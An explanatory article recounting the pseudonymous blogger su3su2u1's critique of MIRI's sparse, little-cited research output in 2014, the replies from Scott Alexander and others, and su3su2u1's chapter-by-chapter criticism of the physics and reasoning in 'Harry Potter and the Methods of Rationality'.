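# su3su2u1's critique of MIRI's research output and of "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality"

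## Who was su3su2u1, and what was MIRI in 2014?

su3su2u1 was the pseudonym of a blogger on Tumblr, a social blogging site, who in 2014 and 2015 wrote critically about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and about "Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality" (HPMOR), a long fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders. The pseudonym comes from SU(3)×SU(2)×U(1), the symmetry group of the standard model of particle physics. MIRI is a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence smarter than humans. su3su2u1's main charge was that it presented itself to donors as a research institute but had published very little research, and that hardly any researchers read what it had published.

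Much of MIRI's support came from the "rationalist community", the readers and writers around the websites LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, who were interested in clear reasoning and often in the future of AI. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, defended MIRI against su3su2u1, and most of what survives of the argument comes from his edited record of it.

### MIRI from 2000 to 2014

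According to the EA Forum's page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), and it took its present name in 2013. The EA Forum is the main discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence to try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good.

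MIRI's founding worry was an "intelligence explosion", in which a few key insights lead very quickly to computers so much smarter than people that the computers' decisions determine almost everything about the future. If their goals were badly designed, the result could be a catastrophe for humanity, even if nobody intended harm. MIRI's early name for an advanced AI with goals safe for humanity was "Friendly AI".

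For most of its first thirteen years, the organisation did other work besides research on that problem. Its 2008 website, which Scott Alexander quotes in *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), listed its work as "research, education, and outreach". It ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI and related technologies, and taught "rationality", techniques for reasoning with fewer errors. It also produced essays and papers on what its staff called strategic questions, such as how worried people should be about AI and how soon advanced AI might arrive. Little of this was computer science or mathematics in the usual sense.

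In April 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, announced that the institute had gone from doing three things to doing one, research. The separate Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) had taken over training, and Singularity University had acquired the Summit, which MIRI still helped to produce with little effort. After planning from January to March with advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI had decided to put less effort into outreach and "shift our research priorities to Friendly AI math research".

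Muehlhauser's plan for 2014 went further in the same direction. MIRI would leave most outreach to newer groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT and to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. It would finish a few strategic projects and then cut back on strategic work too. Muehlhauser wanted to hurry because AI researchers who had come to think the problem important were beginning to ask what they and their students could do about it, and MIRI was still developing the technical agenda it would use to answer them.

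One example of the new mathematics is the "Löbian obstacle". According to Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a formal system strong enough for arithmetic that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this if-then statement for every P, because it would then prove every statement, including false ones. This is a problem for an AI that acts only after proving an action safe and is considering whether to build a successor that reasons by the same rules. To approve the successor, the AI must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem rules out that step, and in the simplest version of the problem the AI can trust only successors with weaker reasoning than its own.

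The second example starts from the logician Alfred Tarski's proof that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. In work from one of MIRI's research workshops, Paul Christiano and others looked for a way around this by giving sentences probabilities instead of calling them "true" or "false". The mathematics blogger John Baez had called the result potentially interesting. By Alexander's count, MIRI had held seven such workshops by the autumn of 2014.

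MIRI was small. Alexander put its yearly budget at about $1 million, compared with the $400 million Google had paid for AI researcher Shane Legg's company. He counted fourteen employees and associates with "research" in their titles, a couple of whom worked on social and historical questions. Among the rest, he listed three people with doctorates in mathematics or computer science and two doctoral students. Most of the others had lower degrees in those fields, journal articles or prizes from mathematical competitions.

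These figures come from a sympathetic outsider who disclosed having done odd jobs for MIRI some years earlier, and the count of fourteen does not mean fourteen full-time researchers. Robby, a MIRI employee who joined the discussion, said the institute was short of staff. It had two new researchers who still needed training, and Robby wished it had a full-time science writer so that researchers would not have to split their time between producing new results and writing up old ones.

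### The blogger and the exchange

su3su2u1 gave their credentials in one sentence: "I have a PhD in physics and work in machine learning." They added that they had read some of the institute's technical documents in its SIAI days and had come away unimpressed. Elsewhere they mentioned that they had left physics after graduate school and that they used to teach undergraduates. No reader can check any of this, because checking would require a name.

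Readers can check su3su2u1's physics for themselves. In *su3su2u1 physics tumblr archive*, su3su2u1 explains quantum mechanics through paths. Light takes the quickest route between two points, and a classical particle takes the path of least "action", a quantity built from its kinetic and potential energy. A quantum particle in effect takes every path at once, and each path contributes a wave whose phase is the action divided by the reduced Planck constant, ħ. Another post estimates the size of a hydrogen atom from units alone. The only length that can be made from ħ, the electron's mass m and charge e, and Coulomb's constant k is ħ²/(mke²). This is about 53 picometres, which is the right scale.

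This is standard material, and the later posts on dark matter and gauge symmetry go beyond what most undergraduates learn. It fits the training that su3su2u1 claimed, though someone without a doctorate could have written it. There is less evidence for the second half of the claim. In one post su3su2u1 recalls an early blunder as a data scientist, when an analysis of insurance claims seemed to show that junior staff outperformed senior staff, but managers had been giving the juniors the easy cases. The anecdote is consistent with working as a data analyst, but the blogger is the only source for it.

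The argument with Alexander grew out of a passing remark. After seeing Tumblr users discuss effective altruism, su3su2u1 wrote that their biggest problem with the movement was that most of the effective altruists they knew gave money to MIRI. They acknowledged that this might reflect their acquaintances more than the movement. They wrote that, judging by its output over the past decade, "MIRI is primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization", which made a donation look like spending on personal entertainment. The "fanfic" was HPMOR.

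Alexander thought part of this was mean-spirited, since MIRI itself produced no fan fiction and its employees' spare time was nobody else's business, but he took the rest seriously. He offered three kinds of evidence that MIRI did good work: attention from scientists and public figures, its publications and workshops, and the spread of its former staff and admirers through the technology industry. su3su2u1 answered the first two at length. Robby and another Tumblr user, Tarn, joined in on MIRI's side, and su3su2u1 restated the opening jibe more carefully, saying that MIRI had produced far more well-received fan fiction and blog posts than research.

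By the end, the two sides had narrowed their disagreement to published papers and what other researchers did with them. Alexander edited the exchange into a single post, with his own summaries between the quotations, and published it on Slate Star Codex on 7 October 2014. It drew more than three hundred comments.

The dispute centered on academic publishing. In **peer review**, independent specialists check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. They can reject the paper or ask for changes, and the process often takes months. It does not guarantee that a result is right. In mathematics, much of the benefit comes earlier, when the author has to write out every step. In the comments under Alexander's post, Ilya Shpitser said that significant problems are often found at that stage, and another reader, writing as a research mathematician, said that a "surprising and sad number of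 proofs" fail between the sketch and the finished document.

A **preprint** is a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review, usually on arXiv, a server where specialists in mathematics, physics and computer science look for new work. MIRI often put documents only on its own website instead. su3su2u1 counted six peer-reviewed papers in the institute's history and wanted it to submit its results to journals, or "at the bare minimum" to tidy them up and put them on arXiv.

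A **citation** is a reference in one paper to another, and a paper's citation count is the number of later papers that cite it. su3su2u1 treated citations as a direct measure of which researchers were paying attention to an idea. Counts differ a good deal between fields, because a paper on a widely studied subject has many more readers who might cite it than a paper on a subject with a handful of specialists.

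### What survives of the record

su3su2u1's Tumblr no longer exists. Alexander's post is now the main source for their case against MIRI, and it has the limits of an edited text by one of the parties. Alexander quotes su3su2u1 in long passages and gives them the last word in the argument, which speaks for his fairness. He also replaced some of their sentences with paraphrases in square brackets. He left out the quarrel over MIRI's influence in the technology industry, on the ground that it had sunk into "Dueling Anecdotal Evidence", and he mostly summarised what Robby and Tarn wrote. Without the Tumblr posts, nobody can easily compare his version with the original.

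The other large remnant is on the website of Dan Luu, a programmer, who hosts both the physics posts and the reviews of HPMOR. Luu says that hosting the reviews doesn't mean he endorses or agrees with them. The overall verdict on the novel mentions the death of the novelist Terry Pratchett, which dates it to March 2015, the month HPMOR ended. The reviews are also relevant to the argument about MIRI, because in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, su3su2u1 interrupts a discussion of the novel's second chapter to warn readers against donating to the institute.

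The physics archive contains nothing about MIRI's technical work, and no other collection of posts on that subject appears to survive. The remaining record of su3su2u1's opinion of the mathematics is a few sentences in Alexander's post. There, su3su2u1 found the papers on Löb's theorem interesting and thought the result looked right, but would not have trusted themselves to catch a subtle mistake. The surviving critique concerns how much MIRI published and who took notice, and includes no detailed criticism of any MIRI proof.

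On 9 March 2023, a pseudonymous contributor to the EA Forum wrote that su3su2u1 had been caught using sockpuppets (extra accounts under other names) in a campaign against institutions su3su2u1 disliked. The contributor noted that su3su2u1 denied intending to fake a consensus, but did not describe the accounts or what su3su2u1 had posted from them. The allegation was part of a debate about throwaway accounts that also included *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*.

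If the allegation is true, readers have less reason to trust claims that rest on su3su2u1's word. These include the physics doctorate and the statement that su3su2u1's most-cited physics paper had more citations than all of MIRI's peer-reviewed work together, which nobody can confirm without knowing which paper it was. Readers would also have reason not to treat pseudonymous agreement with su3su2u1 as independent support. The allegation does not affect whether HPMOR's statements about physics are correct, or the number of peer-reviewed papers on MIRI's publication list and how often other researchers cited them, which anyone can look up.

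## Did MIRI publish too little, and was that a fair test?

su3su2u1 started from the fact that MIRI called itself a research institute. If donors were paying for research, then donors should judge MIRI by the research it produced. In the exchange that Alexander collected in *Tumblr on MIRI*, su3su2u1 counted six peer-reviewed papers and thirteen conference presentations in the institute's whole existence. They added that hardly anyone cited this work outside MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford group that also studied the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI wanted AI researchers to take up its ideas, and researchers who take up an idea cite it. su3su2u1 concluded that MIRI was not reaching them.

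MIRI's defenders first read this as advice to publish more because publications bring prestige, and prestige makes researchers listen. su3su2u1 used the last word to correct that reading, arguing that the purpose of outreach was to get AI researchers working on MIRI's ideas, and that citations show directly which researchers are doing so. Famous supporters and popular books mattered only if they led to that work, and su3su2u1 asked, "Why should I measure the means when I can directly measure the ends?"

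### Counting the papers

MIRI's current publication list comes close to su3su2u1's count. Up to October 2014, it has eight journal articles, sixteen conference or workshop papers and seven book chapters. Two of the journal articles appeared in publications closer to magazines, the popular philosophy journal *Think* and *Communications of the ACM*, which goes to members of a computing society. Leaving those out gives six, which may be how su3su2u1 got their number. MIRI may have added to the list since 2014, which could explain why it has three more conference papers than su3su2u1 counted.

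| Period | Journal articles | Conference and workshop papers | Book chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2008 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2009–2011 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 2012–October 2014 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Six papers in fourteen years is about 0.4 a year, or 1.4 with the thirteen conference items. The longer list gives 1.7 a year, or 2.2 with the book chapters. su3su2u1 compared MIRI with physics graduate students, saying that most of those who finish individually publish "that many papers" in about half the time. They may have meant six papers in seven years, which is a little under one a year, or nineteen, which is nearly three a year and would be a lot for one student. Either way, a single student would publish at about twice the rate of the whole institute.

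The comparison is rough because a physics student joins an established group and works on problems that the supervisor expects to yield results, while MIRI chose its problems because it thought them important. Princess_Stargirl, a commenter under Alexander's post, pointed out that mathematicians also choose their problems partly by where they can hope to make progress, because someone without a permanent job can't risk a long period without results. Another commenter, Nita, asked what donors were buying if MIRI was that unlikely to make progress.

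su3su2u1 also separated "papers" from "conference presentations", which is natural for a physicist. In computer science, refereed conference papers are a main form of publication, and counting them fully more than triples MIRI's rate. The venues were modest, though. Nine of the sixteen papers on MIRI's list went to meetings on computing and philosophy, and five to a small conference on artificial general intelligence. Only one had a connection with a leading AI conference, and that was a workshop paper.

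Dividing by the number of researchers helps MIRI less than one might expect. Alexander's figure of fourteen research staff and associates applies only to autumn 2014, and nobody in the exchange gave figures for earlier years. Yudkowsky suggested in the comments that he had long been the only technical researcher. He wrote that publishing "did not make sense when it was just me" and that he would measure MIRI's output from when it hired Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. But if one person did the technical work for most of those years, the comparison with one graduate student becomes fairer. Yudkowsky is also not an author of any of the eight journal articles.

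None of the eight papers contains any Friendly AI mathematics. Their subjects include the accuracy of AI forecasts, the merging of minds through brain uploading, and embryo selection. Half had a co-author from FHI. su3su2u1's count therefore overstated how much MIRI had published on the research it now wanted donors to fund.

MIRI's recent output was above its average. All eight journal articles date from 2012 or later, and with the conference papers MIRI published thirteen items in under three years, or more than four a year. su3su2u1 granted that "a disproportionate number of their successes" were recent. They thought Muehlhauser had found the institute in disorder when he became director and was trying to fix it, but they would not recommend a donation based on a possible improvement. The charge of low output is right for the institute's history as a whole, but much weaker for these last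 three years.

### Were citations the right measure?

su3su2u1 gave no citation totals. They called the count "very low", and MIRI's defenders, who offered no figures either, largely accepted that it was poor. What they disputed was the reason.

Alexander compared MIRI with his own research on a psychiatric screening questionnaire, which three or four teams study, mostly citing one another. He found that Nick Bostrom of FHI often cited MIRI, but so did Marcus Hutter, Roman Yampolskiy and Ben Goertzel, so the group citing one another had four or five members instead of two. A small field limits citations. But FHI worked in much the same field, and Alexander recommended it to sceptical donors partly because it had "oodles of papers and citations and prestige". Oxford's name must have helped FHI, but the size of the field can't fully explain MIRI's few citations.

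A commenter named Jared Harris gave a better reason to expect few citations. Researchers cite work that helps them with their own projects, and even leading theorists in machine learning are usually trying to finish something within six to eighteen months. MIRI would have had to find problems that were soluble in a few years, useful to people building present-day AI, and relevant to the safety of much more powerful systems to win their citations. Good foundational work could fail the second condition. A low citation count is therefore weak evidence that MIRI's ideas were bad, but much better evidence for su3su2u1's actual claim that few researchers were using them.

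su3su2u1 overstated the case in writing that "no one in academia seems to be paying attention". Two of the best-known people in the field, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, had given three pages of their widely used AI textbook to the possibility that success in AI could end the human race, and they cited Yudkowsky there. su3su2u1 replied to this sort of evidence that acknowledging MIRI was different from working with it. They wrote that the most useful thing Russell could do was to publish a well-received technical result with Yudkowsky in a good journal.

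su3su2u1 distrusted endorsements because of cases like BlackLight Power, an energy company whose head, they wrote, "thinks he can make energy by burning water". The company had raised nearly $100 million over two decades, with backing from well-known people in the energy industry. Alexander agreed that outsiders can fall for such a company, but said that MIRI had support from AI specialists, which made outright pseudoscience unlikely. The comparison shows why money and fame prove little, but it gives no reason to think that MIRI resembled BlackLight. su3su2u1 did not say that MIRI's mathematics was bogus.

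Some of MIRI's supporters rejected the measure altogether. They argued that a measure stops being useful once people work to maximise it. Academics who need papers and citations to keep their jobs, they said, spend their time on formatting, resubmitting and pleasing editors, while MIRI had donors and could skip that work. Alexander sympathised, having spent weeks on ethics forms for a study that would take two hours. Sniffnoy, a commenter with some experience of publishing mathematics, answered that mathematics involves little of this red tape and that the hard part is writing the paper.

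su3su2u1 had in any case left room for people who disliked journals. If MIRI's self-published documents were interesting researchers, they wrote, "citations would be flying around", even without peer review. The complaint about academic incentives is a fair objection to counting papers. It does not explain why so few people cited the documents that MIRI had already put on its website.

### Was research really MIRI's job?

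Alexander mainly defended MIRI by arguing that it had spent most of its history on outreach and had done it very well. He compared it with Al Gore's campaign on global warming, and argued that a group that gets the public and the press to take a danger seriously has done what its donors paid for. By 2014 Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were talking about the risks of AI, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which drew partly on MIRI's ideas, was a bestseller. Alexander admitted that he was giving MIRI credit for influence he could not trace.

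su3su2u1 called this advertising, since few of the famous names had published in computer science or pure mathematics. They also rejected the history behind it. They remembered talks from well before 2013 in which SIAI's speakers described Friendly AI research as their primary purpose and claimed to be uniquely able to do it.

Yudkowsky conceded the point in the comments, writing that "Outreach is not what MIRI ever thought its primary job was" and that the job had always been to solve the technical problem. Alexander asked whether that meant MIRI had tried for more than ten years and made little technical progress, as its harshest critics said. Yudkowsky replied that there had been plenty of progress, but that a new field needs a great deal of it before anyone can state crisp results, and until then people have to explain their ideas in person at a whiteboard. This may be true, but donors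 have no way to check what was on the whiteboard. MIRI deserves credit for its outreach, but that doesn't excuse its research record if research was always its main job.

The defence that strategic research had nowhere to be published is stronger. No journal specialised in what would happen after an intelligence explosion, and Alexander thought it unreasonable to expect Russell, in a paper about learning algorithms, to cite a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive. But MIRI's staff published several such pieces in AI, philosophy and policy journals, starting in 2012. The lack of a specialist journal is therefore a better explanation for the small audience than for the eleven years without an article.

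Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made similar complaints in May 2012. It seemed to him that SIAI published little per person and that its core staff spent more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on Friendly AI theory. Yudkowsky seemed occupied with popular books. The institute's 2009 budget was $541,080, which also paid for its other work. MIRI's list has five papers for that year, four at conferences and one only on arXiv. Karnofsky wanted SIAI to test itself against achievements that outsiders could recognise, but found only vague goals in its plans, such as publishing more papers.

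su3su2u1 quoted Karnofsky in support, and this support does not depend on trusting a pseudonymous blogger. Muehlhauser read a draft of the criticism and told Karnofsky that he generally agreed the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or not yet answered in clear writing. But publication was a small part of Karnofsky's case. He mainly objected to SIAI's arguments about AI, and thought that building the kind of "Friendly" agent it had in mind would be more dangerous than building AI as a tool that only gives people information. A longer list of papers would not have met that objection.

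### Too few people, writing too slowly

Rob Bensinger, the MIRI employee whom Alexander calls Robby, gave reasons beyond the general shortage of staff. He said Paul Christiano was working on a publishable version of the result on truth and probability, but was busy, and the job was very large. Bensinger considered Yudkowsky MIRI's best researcher but "very slow at writing formal, technical stuff", and said a mathematics professor had been tutoring him. Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein were spending the rest of 2014 on material for a conference and on an introduction for Russell and other senior people.

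This is a believable account of why the papers were missing, and it agrees with su3su2u1's. They thought staff would have been easy enough to find, because they had recently got four computer science students from a top programme to help with a few days of contract work in return for pizza and beer. But hiring someone to work for years on an obscure problem in logic is very different.

Bensinger wanted a science writer to turn results into papers, which worried several readers more than the shortage did. Ilya Shpitser, one of the commenters who had stressed how often errors turn up during writing, said that writing up a mathematical result clearly is part of the research. Another commenter added that explaining a proof to the writer would take a researcher about as much effort as writing it down.

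### The papers on Löb's theorem

MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle shows why this mattered. An AI that relies on proofs can approve only successors with weaker reasoning than its own, which is a serious defect in a machine that is supposed to improve itself many times. If the first AI reasons at level ten, it can approve a successor at level nine, which can approve one at level eight, and after ten generations the last AI can approve no successor at all.

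Yudkowsky and Herreshoff addressed the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a draft of about 20,000 words. A "tiling" agent will approve building agents very similar to itself, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The draft demonstrates technical ways around the obstacle for agents that use formal logic, extends them to some environments that the agent only partly knows, and gives what its abstract calls "a very crude extension" to agents that reason with probabilities. It leaves open how a probabilistic agent should decide whether to modify itself.

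MIRI wanted proofs because small risks add up. If each rewrite of an AI's code had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals, a million rewrites would ruin them with a probability of about 63%. A proof's conclusion can be false if its axioms are false, but if the axioms are true, further proofs add no risk of this kind. Yudkowsky admitted that the setting was very far from any realistic AI. He compared it to working out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Doing that doesn't give you a chess computer, he argued, but someone who can't do it hasn't understood the problem.

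One reader of the draft doubted that it mattered, because a self-improving AI might resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions, more than an agent searching for proofs. With so many possible designs, the reader argued, work on any one would probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that research has to start somewhere, and that an exact model at least lets people say what it leaves out.

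su3su2u1, who found these papers interesting, was kinder than this. Their complaint was that nobody qualified had checked the result. The announcement of the draft had itself warned that it "has not been reviewed" and might contain mathematical errors, and sixteen months later it was still on MIRI's website in the same condition. MIRI's list still labels it a draft today.

su3su2u1 went slightly too far in saying that none of these results had passed peer review. In the summer of 2014 MIRI researchers presented a paper that used Löb's theorem to get programs to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, at the workshop mentioned above, and a longer version had been on arXiv since January. Another paper on self-reference in self-improving agents came out in conference proceedings. But self-publication was still the norm. MIRI released seven brief technical reports on its own site after a single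 workshop in December 2013.

Yudkowsky saw little point in sending such work to journals. He wrote that nobody at a journal knew or cared about MIRI's premises, and that no reviewer could spot a problem that half a dozen informed colleagues had missed. That may be true of work on a superintelligence's goals, but Löb's theorem is part of ordinary logic, and logicians can check a proof without believing anything about AI. Alexander had already accepted that this was true of MIRI's mathematics in general. When Yudkowsky pointed the commenters to the many technical documents on MIRI's website, Sniffnoy agreed that this answered most of the criticism and asked why MIRI did not put them on arXiv.

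### Is there a proof before someone writes it up?

Shpitser believed that a result is only a promising idea until a mathematician writes it up formally. Jadagul, the research mathematician in the comments, agreed, and thought MIRI needed clean write-ups more than anyone, because its reason for insisting on proofs was that intuition about AI could not be trusted.

Douglas Knight disagreed, saying he had never seen a capable person's interesting result turn out to be wrong while it was being written up. The errors he knew of were found when an audience asked questions, or years after publication. Shpitser answered that he and his colleagues caught mistakes while writing "all the time".

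They tested this on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles announced it in three talks in June 1993. Nick Katz then helped to find a gap by asking questions about the manuscript, and Wiles needed another year and a half to fill it. Jadagul took this to show that nobody would have found the gap without a manuscript. Knight thought that most errors are found when outsiders try to understand a result, though he granted that a manuscript makes them more willing to try. Both accounts support su3su2u1's minimum request, that MIRI tidy its drafts and post them where mathematicians look. The 20,000-word draft on tiling agents lacked readers from outside MIRI's circle, but it was more than a sketch, so the commenters' harshest description, "half-baked", fits it poorly.

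### Did MIRI oversell its result on probability?

The other result MIRI's supporters liked to mention was in a 2013 draft on truth and probability by Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues. They get around Tarski's theorem with a system that gives sentences probabilities, and they claim that the system can describe its own probabilities almost exactly. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, say 0.6 and 0.7, the system gives probability 1 to the statement that it lies between them. The bounds can be as close together as one likes, but the system cannot always give probability 1 to a statement of the exact value.

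A graduate student in machine learning thought the result interesting but said that MIRI had oversold it as progress on AI. The student argued that people predict their own future behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and that programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs, although no method can do so for every program. MIRI would have to show why an advanced AI could not do the same. MIRI's side replied that human self-prediction is far too unreliable for an AI that rewrites itself many times. They also said that Löb's theorem makes it hard for a system to trust its own proofs, which is a different problem from the existence of programs that no method can analyse.

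The second reply is correct about the logic, but it leaves open whether real AI systems will depend on formal proof at all. A referee could have checked the theorem without being able to answer that question. Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the result's importance, and thought it plausible but not obvious that his work was a significant contribution. He also disagreed with MIRI more broadly. In a statement that su3su2u1 quoted against MIRI, he said that he thought a sudden jump to superhuman AI was very unlikely, and that he did not think MIRI was much better prepared for the technical difficulties than future mainstream AI researchers would be.

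## What did the HPMOR reviews criticise, and what did they have to do with MIRI?

HPMOR retells J. K. Rowling's children's books with a different Harry. Rowling's orphaned Harry grows up with his aunt Petunia and her dull, unkind husband, but in Yudkowsky's version, as Moore (2015) explained in recommending the novel, Petunia married an academic, and Harry is scientifically minded and smart-alecky. At eleven he goes to Hogwarts, a school for wizards, where he wants to find out how magic works. He also lectures everyone he meets on physics, genetics, probability and common errors of reasoning, and these lectures are meant to teach readers too.

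su3su2u1 reviewed the novel chapter by chapter and gave it 1.5 stars out of 5, calling it a "largely forgettable, overly long nerd power fantasy". They did find things to praise. The action scenes were brisk, and some of the changes to Rowling's plot were clever. In Yudkowsky's world, for example, wizards cannot pass on powerful spells in writing, which explains why one of the school's founders left a monster under it that could teach his spells to his heir. su3su2u1 also thought that a reader who looked up every scientific reference would learn a lot. A reader who trusted the novel would pick up dozens of wrong ideas.

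### The cat and the conservation of energy

In chapter 2, Professor McGonagall visits Harry's family to prove that magic exists. She levitates his father and then turns into a cat. Harry takes the levitation calmly, but the transformation appals him. He shouts that she has violated conservation of energy, which follows from the form of the quantum Hamiltonian, and that rejecting it destroys unitarity and leads to faster-than-light signalling.

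**Conservation of energy** means that energy can change form but the total stays the same. The **Hamiltonian** is the mathematical expression for a system's energy, and in quantum mechanics it also determines how the system changes over time. Quantum mechanics predicts the probabilities of different measurement results, and **unitarity** guarantees that they add up to 1. **Faster-than-light signalling** would mean sending a message that arrives before light could. Physicists have strong reason to think this is impossible, because relativity implies that some observers would see the message arrive before it was sent.

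su3su2u1 thought that Harry should have been worrying about perpetual motion, and set readers an exercise to show why. Two carts hang from a pulley, with an elephant in the upper cart and a man in the lower one. The elephant goes down and pulls the man up. At the bottom the elephant turns into a man, at the top the man turns into an elephant, and the carts are ready to go again. With a 5,000 kg elephant, a 70 kg man and a drop of 10 metres, each cycle releases

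(5,000 − 70) kg × 9.81 m/s² × 10 m ≈ 484 kJ.

That is enough to bring almost 1.5 litres of water to the boil. One cycle a minute would supply about 8 kilowatts forever, if changing shape takes no energy.

su3su2u1 added that the levitation had already broken the law, so Harry should have been upset sooner. This is unfair to Harry. Lifting a man by a metre takes less than a kilojoule, which some hidden source could supply. A woman who becomes a small cat loses perhaps 50 kg, and by Einstein's E = mc² that much mass is equivalent to more than 1,000 megatons of TNT.

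The objection about unitarity is much better. According to a theorem by the mathematician Emmy Noether, energy is constant if the laws of physics are the same at all times. Unitarity is a separate requirement. If H is the Hamiltonian, the average energy changes at the rate

d⟨H⟩/dt = ⟨∂H/∂t⟩,

which is zero if H does not itself change with time. The total probability stays at 1 either way.

Suppose measuring an electron in a magnetic field has a 70% chance of giving the energy −E and a 30% chance of giving +E. The average is −0.4E. If the field doubles, the two possible energies become −2E and +2E and the average becomes −0.8E, but the chances stay at 70% and 30%. In a laboratory, the equipment that produces the field accounts for the missing energy. If the laws of physics changed like this, nothing would account for it, and energy conservation would fail while unitarity held.

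su3su2u1 was too quick to dismiss the last part of Harry's speech, writing that none of this had much to do with faster-than-light signalling. Breaking unitarity can in fact lead to it. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and each has one of a pair of "entangled" particles, which have a 50% chance of both being "up" and a 50% chance of both being "down". In ordinary quantum mechanics, nothing Alice does to her particle changes Bob's chances. Now give Alice a device that breaks unitarity by shrinking the probability of "down" from 50% to 10%. The total is then only 60%, and scaling it back to 100% makes "up" about 83% likely. Bob's particles would immediately start coming up "up" more often, and Alice could use this to send him a message.

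Physicists found a similar problem in a version of quantum mechanics that Steven Weinberg proposed in 1989. Its equations were nonlinear, so a combination of two states no longer developed as the sum of its parts. Nicolas Gisin showed in 1990 that this would allow faster-than-light signals. Joseph Polchinski showed in 1991 that restricting the theory could prevent them, but only by allowing communication between different branches of the quantum state. Weinberg's theory kept the total probability at 1, so these results are about linearity, which full unitarity requires in addition to constant total probability. Harry therefore had some reason to think that losing unitarity would allow faster-than-light signals, although he was wrong to think that violating conservation of energy would destroy unitarity.

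su3su2u1 also complained that most readers would get nothing out of such a sentence. They stopped quoting before Harry turned to plainer questions. The admiring *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality book review* quotes more of the speech, in which he asks how McGonagall can go on thinking with a cat-sized brain. Anyone can follow that.

### Did Yudkowsky mean Harry to be wrong?

One defence of the novel is that Harry is a child and his mistakes are deliberate. su3su2u1 accepted that some of them might be, but thought deliberate mistakes were a terrible way to teach, because readers can't tell which of Harry's explanations to trust.

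Yudkowsky gave his side in July 2025, when Gretta Duleba interviewed him for *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*. He described Harry as an unrestrained version of "me at age eighteen" and said he meant some of Harry's reasoning to fail. In chapter 25, Harry concludes that the people of Atlantis must have built the source of magic and programmed it to respond to the words "Wingardium Leviosa". He then slumps over the breakfast table. su3su2u1 compared this reasoning to the case for intelligent design. Yudkowsky told Duleba that Harry slumps because he has noticed a contradiction, since the words are mangled Latin and Atlantis predates Latin by thousands of years. Many readers missed this, and Yudkowsky wished he had added the word "Contradiction".

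He had not been endorsing the argument, then, but his explanation supports the complaint about teaching. The defence also fails for physics without time, a subject on which Harry was speaking for the author. In a note to chapter 29, which su3su2u1 quotes, Yudkowsky conceded that two ideas he had used were not established science, namely that people understand others by simulating them in their own brains and a form of quantum physics without time. But he added that he would be shocked if the final theory of physics had time in it.

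su3su2u1 made mistakes too. In chapter 23, Harry suggests that magic depends on one recessive gene, so that a wizard needs two copies. He tests this on "Squibs", non-magical people from wizard families. If each has one copy, a quarter of the children of two Squibs should be wizards, and Harry's friend Draco finds 6 out of 28, close to the expected 7. su3su2u1 objected that on this theory two wizards could only have wizard children, so Squibs could not exist. But the notes to Gretta Duleba's interview define a Squib as having at least one magical parent. A wizard who marries a non-magical person without the gene will have children with one copy each, just as Harry's theory needs. su3su2u1 was on firmer ground in saying that Harry ignored other theories, such as one gene that switches magic on and several more that determine its strength.

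### A scientist who stops doing science

su3su2u1's most frequent complaint was that Harry hardly ever does an experiment: "He looks at things, thinks real hard, and knows the answer." Harry resolves to defeat death but never examines the archway that wizards believe leads to the afterlife. He wonders how he can see while wearing an invisibility cloak, settles on an explanation, and then considers how to exploit it.

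The main exception is in chapter 22, where Harry suspects that the exact words of a spell don't matter. He alters some spells and has his classmate Hermione try them without telling her which ones he changed. He turns out to be wrong. su3su2u1 liked this and had expected the whole novel to be like it, but the research fades out a few chapters later. Harry receives a diary of magical research by the medieval scholar Roger Bacon and barely starts translating it. su3su2u1 reckoned that by chapter 87 Harry had done no science for about sixty chapters. His one real discovery, how to transform part of an object instead of the whole, does save his life near the end.

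Readers were still arguing about this in 2025. In the comments under Gretta Duleba's interview, one reader wrote that Harry praises testing, but his first guess is usually right. Another replied that Harry is wrong about most things and just lucky, and that the danger of overconfidence is a major theme. This reply would be stronger if Harry's mistakes had worse consequences for him.

su3su2u1 thought that nothing in the story had lasting consequences. When McGonagall locks the device that lets Harry travel back in time, he finds another student who has one. He takes on a huge debt to save Hermione from prison, and it disappears soon after a troll kills her. Then the villain, Voldemort, brings her back to life. Yudkowsky said in an answer that Gretta Duleba passed on to readers that he had planned Hermione's death from the start, because in the fan fiction he had read, a troll loose in a school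 never did any serious harm. Her death does change what Harry wants, so it's too strong to say that nothing matters. But Harry does little to bring her back, and in the end somebody else does it for him.

The charge of contempt is easier to support. Harry decides within minutes that Ron Weasley, his best friend in Rowling's books, is stupid, and more or less agrees when Draco suggests there's no reason for Ron to exist. He thinks of people who disappoint him as "NPCs", the background characters in a game. A novelist can give a hero this flaw without sharing it, but su3su2u1 objected that Yudkowsky kept making the other characters foolish so that Harry would be right about them. Yudkowsky said that he aimed to make every character "awesome" and had not tried to treat McGonagall unfairly.

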